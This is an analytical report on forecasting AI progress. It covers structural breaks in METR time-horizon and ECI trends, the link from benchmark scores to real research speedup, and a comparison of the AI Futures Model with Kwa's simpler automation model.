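Suppose growth in the ECI varies by three points from year to year, and there are two years of data from before the break. Three months after the break, the threshold is 6.4 points a year, so even a change of seven points barely justifies dropping the old data. After a full year the threshold is 3.7, and the case for dropping them is clear. Keeping everything or dropping everything are also not the only options. The best weight for the old average is

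w = (s²/n₁) / (δ² + s²/n₀ + s²/n₁)

which comes to 14% after one year in this example. The difficulty is that w depends on δ, and the forecaster has to estimate δ from the same short record.

Pesaran and Timmermann also considered averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths, which avoids having to estimate the break's date or size. METR's three doubling times from January 2026 can be used as the estimates from different windows. The table starts from a time horizon of 27 hours.

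| Data used | Doubling time | Wait for month-long tasks | Wait for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 17 months | 7.1 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 11 months | 4.7 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8 months | 3.2 years |
| Average of the three growth rates | 125 days | 11 months | 4.5 years |

Recent data count three times in the average because every window includes them, while data from before 2023 count once. This weighting is sensible when a break is likely but uncertain, though the average doesn't show how much the result depends on the window.

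The most recent window doesn't always give the most accurate forecast. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about six hours in December 2025. Extrapolating from there at the three rates gives about 20, 35 and 81 hours eleven months later, when METR measured up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. The comparison is rough, but the shortest window, which gave 81 hours, missed by the most. It covered a period of unusually fast growth, and a forecaster who always extends the latest slope will overshoot whenever such a period ends.

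### Leaving room for the next break

Choosing a window deals with past breaks. A forecast for several years ahead also has to allow for new ones, which could raise or lower growth. Suppose breaks arrive at random at a rate of q a year, and each raises or lowers annual growth by δ with equal probability. After t years, they add

variance = q × δ² × t³ / 3

to the uncertainty about the level. The cube appears because a longer forecast gives more time for breaks to happen and more time for each one to build up. In the random walk with an estimated slope, the variance grows only with the square of the distance, so future breaks eventually outweigh every other source of error in that model.

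The four years of data behind Epoch AI's first analysis contain one break, of about seven points a year, so we can set q to 0.25 and δ to 7.

| Years ahead | Gain at 15 points a year | Standard deviation from future breaks | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 11–19 |
| 3 | 45 | 10.5 | 24–66 |
| 5 | 75 | 23 | 31–119 |

Future breaks hardly affect the forecast one year ahead. At three years, the lower end of the range is what the old slope of eight points a year would have given. These ranges leave out ordinary shocks and errors in estimating the current slope, so a complete interval would be wider.

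The rate of breaks is the weakest part of the calculation, because one break in four years is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to more than one a year. Other technologies offer some guidance, but a forecaster has to choose q largely by judgement and should show the range for more than one value of q.

A break that has already happened needs separate treatment because it affects the whole forecast period. If the frontier is now advancing at 1.4 times the slope of 15 points a year, it gains 63 points in three years, just inside the range above. If METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic applied to the whole frontier, the gain would be 90 points, well outside that range. The forecaster can weight each possibility and combine the distributions, as with competing curves.

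There are also reasons to expect breaks in both directions. Slower growth in compute would lower the slope, and so might the end of easy gains from reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. The slope would rise if AI did more of the research. If upward breaks are twice as likely as downward ones, the centre of the three-year forecast rises by less than three points, from 45 to about 48, and the range remains about 40 points wide.

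## From a benchmark forecast to effects in the world

A forecast of the ECI or of METR's time horizon is a forecast of test results, but most people who use one want to know something else, such as how much AI will speed up research. To predict that, the forecaster needs a second response model, with the benchmark result as its input and the real-world effect as its output. This model has its own errors, which the forecaster must include when turning a bound on the benchmark into a bound on the effect.

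Let h be the benchmark time horizon and r the length of real task that AI completes at the same success rate. A simple link between them is

log₂ r = a + b × log₂ h + e

Here a sets the level, b is the number of doublings in r for each doubling of h, and e is the error.

Suppose the benchmark forecast is 100 hours with a 95% range of 67 to 150, a factor of 1.5 either way. Suppose also that b is 1 and that AI handles real tasks a tenth as long as benchmark tasks, but the forecaster knows this ratio only to within a factor of four either way. The two ranges are then 0.58 and 2 doublings either side of the centre. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

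√(0.58² + 2²) = 2.08 doublings, or a factor of 4.2

The forecast for real work is 10 hours, with a range of 2.4 to 42. Knowing the benchmark result exactly would only narrow the range to 2.5 to 40 hours, so improving the benchmark forecast is almost no use until someone better measures how benchmark results relate to real work.

The effect on forecast dates is smaller. If the horizon doubles every four months, the uncertainty about when AI will complete real tasks of a given length grows from about two months either side to about eight months either side. An error in b is more serious, as is any error in slope. If b is 0.5, the length of real tasks AI can complete grows at half the benchmark's pace, and the gap between the two keeps widening.

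### The limits METR puts on its own measure

In January 2026 METR published a note by a researcher on the time-horizon paper, who thought people were drawing conclusions the evidence didn't support. One limit is that horizons vary with the kind of work. Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Even within software, task length isn't always a good guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

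Developers can train models on any task a computer can mark, so a benchmark would overstate real performance unless its tasks were more realistic than the developers' own training tasks. METR considers such a benchmark hard to build. All the tasks in the suite are also self-contained, whereas most months-long projects involve other people. It is therefore unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

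Many jobs also need success rates well above 50%. According to METR, some critical, hard-to-check tasks are worth automating only at success rates like 98%. On the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon is 12 hours at 50% success but about a minute at 98%. The one-minute figure is an extrapolation, and the task suite is much too small to test it. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty.

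To turn a horizon into a research speedup, METR would need to know how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. Leaving out the waiting, a simple version is

time with AI = prompting + checking + (1 − p) × time by hand

where p is the AI's chance of success. Take a four-hour task with 15 minutes of prompting and 45 of checking. At 50% success, the person spends three hours on average, a speedup of 1.3. At 80%, they spend 1.8 hours, a speedup of 2.2. On the Opus 4.6 curve, that improvement requires a horizon ten times as long. An AI that never failed would still give a speedup of only four, and if checking took two hours instead of 45 minutes, using the AI at 50% success would be slower than doing without it.

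Work like this helps explain a puzzle that Epoch AI raised when the best models had time horizons of about an hour. People still wrote their own emails, even though most take less than an hour to write.

### Witkin's objections

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR acknowledged in its original paper that its tasks differ from real ones. For example, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the tasks never involve other agents. METR scored the tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

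This result is a good argument against treating the horizon as a level of real-world ability. But it only covers models up to early 2025, and a forecast from the trend depends on whether models improve more slowly on messy tasks than on tidy ones. Todd points out that METR found similar rates of improvement on both. In the formula above, messiness lowers a and leaves b near 1, at least over the range METR tested, which included no tasks as messy as original research.

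Witkin also objects to the human timings. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the paper used 286 successful attempts on 97 of its tasks, about three each. METR paid people by the hour, which rewarded slow work, though bonuses partly offset this. By Witkin's description, anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, and the fastest person received a further bonus of their full rate multiplied by the same average. At $75 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, someone who finishes first in two hours earns $600 including bonuses, as does someone who succeeds in six hours without coming first. The fastest person therefore earns the same for four fewer hours of work, but a person with no chance of coming first earns more by taking longer.

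METR defends the timings in a note that doesn't name Witkin. The task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so random errors in them barely affect the doubling time. METR concedes that top engineers would be faster than the people it timed, so using their times instead would shorten the horizons. If hourly pay encouraged people to pad their times, that would distort the trend only if they padded more on longer tasks.

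Witkin's other concern is memorisation. Of the 35 groups of tasks Witkin could identify, 11 had published solutions, and another ten had public tasks without solutions. METR later checked for this by dropping public tasks, which cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. This suggests that even a large effect from memorisation would be smaller than the uncertainty about how benchmark results relate to real work.

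### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can measure real work by recording what happens when their own researchers give tasks to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports such data for January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

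OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, counts tasks the agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared the companies' data with benchmark forecasts that same month. Naam estimates that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google at 80% success. Naam then used the ECI to extrapolate METR's horizons, using the rule that a five-point gain doubles the 80% horizon. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which implies roughly nine hours and six hours. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, overshot by more than 100 times.

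Naam also finds that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly than either the scenario or the extrapolation implied. METR's 131-day doubling time would have given a 1.9-fold rise over those four months.

OpenAI's two rows of success rates allow a rough check. If we place each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's type of curve through the two points, we can read off a horizon at any success rate.

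| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The estimated rate of progress on real work therefore depends on the success threshold. At 50% success, the agents' time horizon on real work has grown nearly as fast as METR's benchmark trend (b is about 0.9). At 80%, it has grown much more slowly (b is about 0.2), because the agents gained proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. If both rates continued for two years, the 50% horizon would grow 28-fold and the 80% horizon 2.4-fold.

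The 80% row is much weaker than the other, because neither group of tasks had a success rate near 80%. If October's success on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes and its doubling time under five months. A fit that included shorter tasks would be more reliable. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

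Several biases in the comparison of levels make the agents look worse than they are. METR timed people who were new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier based its estimates of task length on such an expert, adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about three and four. METR also checks that its tasks are solvable, whereas a researcher can ask for something impossible. And because agents cost little compared with a researcher's time, people may try them on tasks the agents will probably fail.

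The choice of tasks can also distort the trend in either direction. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate as models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. If researchers made only these two kinds of request and the share for monitoring grew from 20% to 40%, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents did not improve. If researchers instead moved on to harder tasks of the same estimated length, the data would understate progress.

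Google's figures cover a single period, so they give no growth rate. However, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon should not be read as the length of task a company can safely hand over. The claim that real-world progress is much slower is less secure, because it holds at an 80% success rate but not at 50%. Which rate is relevant depends on how serious a failure would be. A researcher who can spot a bad result in a minute may accept 50%. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 16-minute horizon at 80% because the system works under human direction.

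### From merged code to research output

A forecaster can also start from researchers' output instead of task lengths. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work at everything to get the same benefit without AI.

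Kwa's simplest model treats research output Y as a product of code, N, and everything else, O:

Y = N^β × O^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and the other work stays the same, uplift is M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that code and other work can substitute for each other to a particular degree. Kwa varied that degree, assuming that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

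| Relationship between code and other work | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (elasticity 0.5) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Middle case (elasticity 1) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Substitutes (elasticity 2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Uplift is almost the same whether coding and researchers' other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers move time away from coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times the code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough.

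The uplift estimate is less precise than the table makes it look, because it also depends on β. Kwa fixed β at 0.5 for simplicity and said a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift is 1.9 with β at 0.3 and 4.3 with β at 0.7, a far wider range than the one in the table.

The other doubtful assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Adjusting for that factor leaves a 4.4-fold rise in code. Kwa combined this with a model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, and got an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code they hardly need because it has become easy or fun. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. Kwa's overall estimate was about 2.5.

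Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush accepted that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. With β at 0.5, that gives an uplift of 1.6.

Research also needs compute, so uplift for researchers doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that, with compute held fixed, the speedup might be uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 would then speed up research by a factor of 1.8, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5.

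### Are productivity measures any tighter?

Rush's 2.5-fold increase with β at 0.3 gives an uplift of 1.3, and the full eightfold increase with β at 0.7 gives 4.3. Applying Greenblatt's exponent turns this into an overall speedup of 1.2 to 2.2. The top of that range is about 1.9 times the bottom, the same ratio as in METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the change in slope of Anthropic's index. So the productivity data don't give a tighter bound than the benchmark does. Some of the apparent precision also comes from the exponent, since raising any range to the power 0.55 shrinks it.

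Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up can give wrong answers. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A randomised trial avoids that error, but Kwa reports that developers have since become so unwilling to work without AI that METR couldn't run another.

OpenAI instead asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth a full team without them, each remaining person is about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are still opinions, but choosing between two resources may be easier than estimating a percentage speedup.

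Measures of activity are even less informative. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the time agents spent working for each OpenAI researcher had risen 11-fold by October, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per day. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier from late 2024. The index's growth rate is averaged over a longer period, which would hide a recent speedup, but these figures give no sign that the pace of progress rose nearly as much as agent use. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

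Productivity data are most useful for calibrating the second response model. A company that recorded benchmark scores and research output over the same months could estimate a and b instead of assuming them, then extrapolate using the benchmark trend. METR suggests collecting the data from coding-tool logs or screen recordings, which would show how much human time each task still takes.

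## Checking a simple model against detailed models that disagree

A detailed model's dates can differ from a simple model's by a decade or more, and the difference alone doesn't show which model is wrong. The forecaster has to find the assumption that causes it and check whether any data support that assumption.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model is a good test case because its developers explain their revisions. The December 2025 announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), divides progress into three stages. First, AI takes over coding until it becomes an "automated coder" that could replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. It then develops research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. After that, AI improves itself without human help, though in some simulations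 this stalls until more compute is available.

The developers start from METR's time-horizon trend and give three reasons not to simply extend it. Compute and staff may grow more slowly, which would slow the trend, and AI may speed up AI research, which would accelerate it. They also expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially even without that speedup, because they think a sufficiently capable AI would have an unlimited horizon.

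Thomas Kwa summarised the model's equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement. The central ones are

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency S = research effort / S^β

Experiment throughput combines coding labour with compute for experiments, and neither can fully replace the other. Adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns, so ten times as many coders contribute only about three times as much. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Better software (higher S) raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and research taste, and both of these further increase research effort.

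The model uses METR's data mainly to help set how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The developers relate past time horizons to effective compute, then extend that relationship to the 80% horizon they think an automated coder requires. Eli Lifland put the required horizon at about 125 years and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at three years. Kwa thought even three years was far more than necessary, and said it was unclear what a three-year horizon would mean in practice.

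### The parameter that moves the date by two decades

To reach such horizons, the developers have to decide whether each doubling gets easier. They use a factor d. If the first doubling takes one unit of progress in effective compute (measured on a logarithmic scale), the second takes d units, the third d², and so on. After n doublings the total is

(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is 1, every doubling takes the same amount and the total is n. Suppose effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes 5.5 months, the developers' estimate in December 2025. Going from half-hour tasks to 125-year tasks takes 19 doublings.

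| d | Time for 19 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.9 years |
| 0.92 | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 8.7 years |
| 1.05 | 14 years |

In the full model, compute growth also slows, which pushes late dates even later. This effect produces the swing from 2028 to 2049 for the automated coder in Kwa's note for METR. Starting from the model's default settings, a developer raised d to 0.99 and got January 2040. With Kokotajlo's other parameters, changing to a pure exponential moved the date from 2029 to 2034.

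The developers chose a median of 0.92 for d largely by judgement. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, Lifland describes estimating how hard different doublings would be without checking the implied d. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave about 0.7, which means the later step would need only about a seventh as much progress as the earlier one. Lifland rejected 0.7 for the whole curve because it fitted the past badly and looked too aggressive compared with other trends.

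METR's data don't settle the matter. At d = 0.92, six doublings shorten the doubling time by 39%. METR's estimate for models since 2023 is 33% shorter than its estimate for the whole period since 2019, which is roughly compatible with 0.92 but also with the single jump noted earlier. Lifland relied mainly on conceptual arguments, including that very long tasks mostly test planning and recovery from mistakes, skills that transfer between long tasks better than specialised knowledge does.

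### titotal's critique of the earlier model

The same kind of curve had already caused a dispute. The forecast behind *AI 2027* gave 45% weight to a version in which each doubling took 10% less progress than the last. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, argued that neither theory nor data justified this. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, such a curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds 36 doublings to reach any given horizon but doesn't change that date.

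The developers replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This makes the curve coherent, but the forecast then depends almost entirely on the present doubling time and d, and the data provide little evidence about d.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it disagreed with the developers' own estimates of how much AI had sped up research in the past. The cause was a coding error. The model interpolated between a present research speed of 1.1 times normal and a future speed of 8.5 times, and halfway there it gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.1. The developers had meant to interpolate the gain above normal speed, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.9. Correcting this delayed the median date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder, by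 nine months. All the fixes that followed from titotal's and another critic's comments, along with a few of the developers' own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The developers still disagreed that the model was bad. They argued that people have to act on some view of when powerful AI will arrive, and that intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. titotal preferred plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project agreed with that aim, but Lifland pointed out that "extreme uncertainty" could mean giving equal odds to each of the next thousand years, or giving at least a little weight to the often short forecasts of executives and researchers at AI companies. These two readings, he said, call for very different plans.

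Titotal had the better case on the narrower question of how much the model's range should count as evidence. A few months of scrutiny moved the median by more than two years, through corrections to the code and assumptions rather than new measurements of AI.

### How the forecast dates moved

The new model in December 2025 moved the forecast for the superhuman coder later again. With median parameters and a horizon that grows faster than exponentially, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference.

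| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

The developers tie only 0.6 of those years directly to new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than they had expected. The largest item came partly from an assumption they hadn't noticed in the old model, which implied that doubling research effort would permanently double the pace of software progress. The model made no allowance for improvements becoming harder to find.

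Newspapers compared the old model's most likely year with the new median, which distorted the change. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, from January 2026, calls this comparison wrong. When *AI 2027* appeared, its developers considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

The forecasts then moved back towards the present. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New data played a larger part this time. METR had revised its tasks and measured new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the present doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). But Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because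 he found Opus 4.6 impressive. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a constant four-month doubling time, and no measurement shows which requirement is right.

Two older detailed models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, estimate the training compute needed for AGI from comparisons with the human brain. They then simulate how much sooner AGI arrives when AI automates part of the research. Davidson's original settings gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than the model assumed, and updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, which also lets AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress, gives 2034 with its median parameters. These dates are close to the AI Futures Model's, but Davidson's model inspired many of that model's design choices, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than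 it may look.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

In February 2026 Kwa built a smaller model in about 15 hours of work. It leaves out the time horizon and uses the S-shaped formula given at the start of the report, in which the share f of AI research tasks that AI can automate rises with effective compute, C × S. A second equation describes how research improves the software:

growth rate of S = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ / S^β

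L is human research labour. If AI does 90% of the tasks almost instantly, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10%, so their labour there counts ten times as much. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help, and β again makes improvements harder to find.

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth in S in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 25–50% |
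| 1/v, how slowly automation responds to effective compute | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns to research, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| β | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

The simulation draws each uncertain value independently from its range, with values near the middle more likely. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most runs get there by the early to mid-2030s. Several of Kwa's assumptions delay the date, including that AI never automates the last of the work and that its strength at some tasks can't make up for human slowness at others. Kwa's equation for labour and compute makes the date earlier, because it allows unlimited compute to produce unlimited progress.

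Most of the growth in effective compute in this model comes from trends that were already under way, rather than from feedback. Going from 40% to 99% automation multiplies each researcher's effective labour by 60 (0.6 / 0.01). But α is about 0.21 at the middle of the assumed ranges, and 60^0.21 is only about 2.4.

### Working the model by hand

Because feedback is fairly weak, a forecaster can get close to the model's answer with a calculator. Suppose automation was 40% in January 2026 and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, with no feedback and no slowdown. The S-shaped formula becomes a straight line if we replace f with its log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)). These have to rise from ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 to ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, a distance of 5.0. Effective compute grows by ln 13 = 2.56 a year on the same scale, so

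years to 99% = (1/v) × 5.0 / 2.56 = 1.95 × (1/v)

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Years after January 2026 | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,800-fold | 2.9 | Late 2028 |
| 3 | 3.3 million-fold | 5.8 | Late 2031 |
| 4.2 | 1.3 billion-fold | 8.2 | Early 2034 |

The middle row is close to the full model's 2032, but the agreement is worse at the slow end. With 1/v at 3.6, the hand calculation gives the start of 2033, whereas the median in Kwa's sensitivity analysis reaches 2036 at about the same 1/v. Slower runs spend more time in the period after 2029, when growth in compute and human labour weakens.

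Varying a single parameter therefore moves the answer by more than five years, and that parameter's range is an educated guess. Changing the starting level of automation from 25% to 50%, the whole range Kwa allows, moves the middle row by only 1.3 years. Kwa's analysis of the full model likewise found that 1/v and β had the largest effects. The median is 2034 when β is 0.9, near the top of its range.

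Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. The exception is broad and includes a slowdown in compute and labour around 2030 with no new methods to take their place. A commenter on METR's note called the model "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040. The note doesn't present the output as Kwa's full opinion, and Kwa says not to put much weight on the exact dates. Kwa also thinks a backtest is probably not feasible.

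### The case for each kind of model

The best argument for Kwa's model is that it avoids d, which depends on how hard it is to go from a one-year horizon to a two-year one. No one can observe that difficulty, and different assumptions about it move the AI Futures Model's date by decades. Kwa's f and v refer to work that researchers are doing now, so companies could in principle measure them with trials, surveys and records of what people delegate to AI. A reader can also reproduce the main result in a few lines and quickly see which guess matters.

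The AI Futures Model's developers later accepted much of this. In the Q2.5 update, Lifland and colleagues write that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", one of which is that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to set the compute requirement, company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes programmers), and gave uplift the most weight. Their simple version of the uplift method has three parameters. If u is uplift now, U is the uplift of an automated coder and D is the doubling time of u − 1, then

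wait = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These imply a wait of 21 months, or until spring 2028 if we start from mid-2026. Uplift is easier to interpret than a 125-year task, but estimates of it are poor. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible present value, and Anthropic's staff survey gave 4. With the other two parameters fixed, those figures imply waits of 44 and 13 months.

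The case for the detailed model is that it includes factors Kwa leaves out, most clearly research taste. In Kwa's equation, a hundredfold increase in effective labour raises research output only about 2.6-fold, because compute for experiments remains scarce. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so in the AI Futures Model it multiplies research effort directly. The developers originally assumed that a top researcher has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. If AI gave every researcher that taste, research would gain more than it does from automating 99% of the work in Kwa's model. In 38% of the developers' December simulations, once AI had fully automated research, improvements in taste alone were enough to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last.

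Kwa excludes that possibility and presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards. The limit is sensible, but a reader could easily miss it and think the model's range also bounds the speed of later progress.

Kwa also assumes that capability growth speeds up only through its inputs. Redwood Research's 2026 analysis, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, argues that this is already false for large software tasks whose results are easy to check. On such tasks an AI can keep testing and repairing its work, so beyond some length each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. On other tasks, AI often fails to recognise its own errors. If the argument is right, d is below 1 for the easy-to-check tasks, and a model with one steady rate will underestimate progress on them.

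Writing a mechanism down also lets readers criticise it. The developers say that if they left a factor out, they would adjust for it by intuition anyway, and readers couldn't inspect the adjustment. The *AI 2027* model, for example, neglected diminishing returns, and people could find that mistake only because the model was explicit. But many of the added numbers are guesses. One parameter in the AI Futures Model is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour and no more compute, and Lifland's 90% interval for it runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

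### Tracing a narrow range to its source

A forecaster comparing two models' ranges should first check that both use the same milestone and assume the same conditions. Kwa predicts 99% automation of AI research, while the AI Futures Model's automated coder milestone covers only coding. In the hand calculation with 1/v at 3, AI reaches 90% automation after 3.0 years and 99% after 5.8, so a small change in the milestone moves the date by almost three years. Forecasts can also assume different conditions. Since their Q2.5 update, Lifland and colleagues have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, but some of their earlier forecasts didn't make clear whether they assumed this.

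The width of the range should also be measured as a ratio, the latest wait divided by the earliest. If all progress doubled in speed, the hand calculation's range of 2.9 to 8.2 years would shrink from 5.3 years wide to 2.7 with no new knowledge of 1/v, but the ratio would stay at 2.8. When a reader asked whether a year of new data should narrow its forecast, AI Futures Project answered that it should on average, but that the range could easily widen if progress was slower than expected, because the probability would spread over more distant years, when compute and labour would grow more slowly.

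To measure how much the data contribute, the forecaster runs the model once with only the assumed ranges and again after fitting it to observations. Any narrowing between the two runs comes from the data, and the formula for observational constraints gives the expected amount. Kwa's model has no fitting step, so the width of its range comes entirely from its assumptions. The AI Futures Model does use METR's data, which considerably narrow the range for the present doubling time but hardly narrow the range for d. If fitting to those data makes the range for distant dates much narrower, the forecaster should look for a cause other than the data.

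The next check is to replace the assumed values and ranges, one at a time, with ones that another informed person would defend. According to Kwa's note, David Rein of METR would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2. Using his range raises the shortest wait from 2.9 to 4.1 years and narrows the range of waits by more than a fifth, without any new data. Parameters fixed at a single value need the same check, because the range leaves out their uncertainty. Kwa fixes growth in software efficiency at fivefold a year, but Anson Ho's 80% interval for algorithmic progress, mentioned earlier, runs from twofold to 50-fold.

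Finally, the forecaster adds the mechanisms the simple model omits, one at a time. Kwa's S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 100%, so AI approaches full automation without reaching it. The AI Futures Model's curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, which lets AI automate coding fully. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The table applies these changes to the hand calculation, with 1/v at its lowest, middle and highest values.

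| Change | Years to 99% (1/v = 1.5) | Years to 99% (1/v = 3) | Years to 99% (1/v = 4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Software efficiency grows twofold a year | 4.5 | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| Software efficiency grows 50-fold a year | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Ceiling of 105% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Ceiling of 95% | Never | Never | Never |

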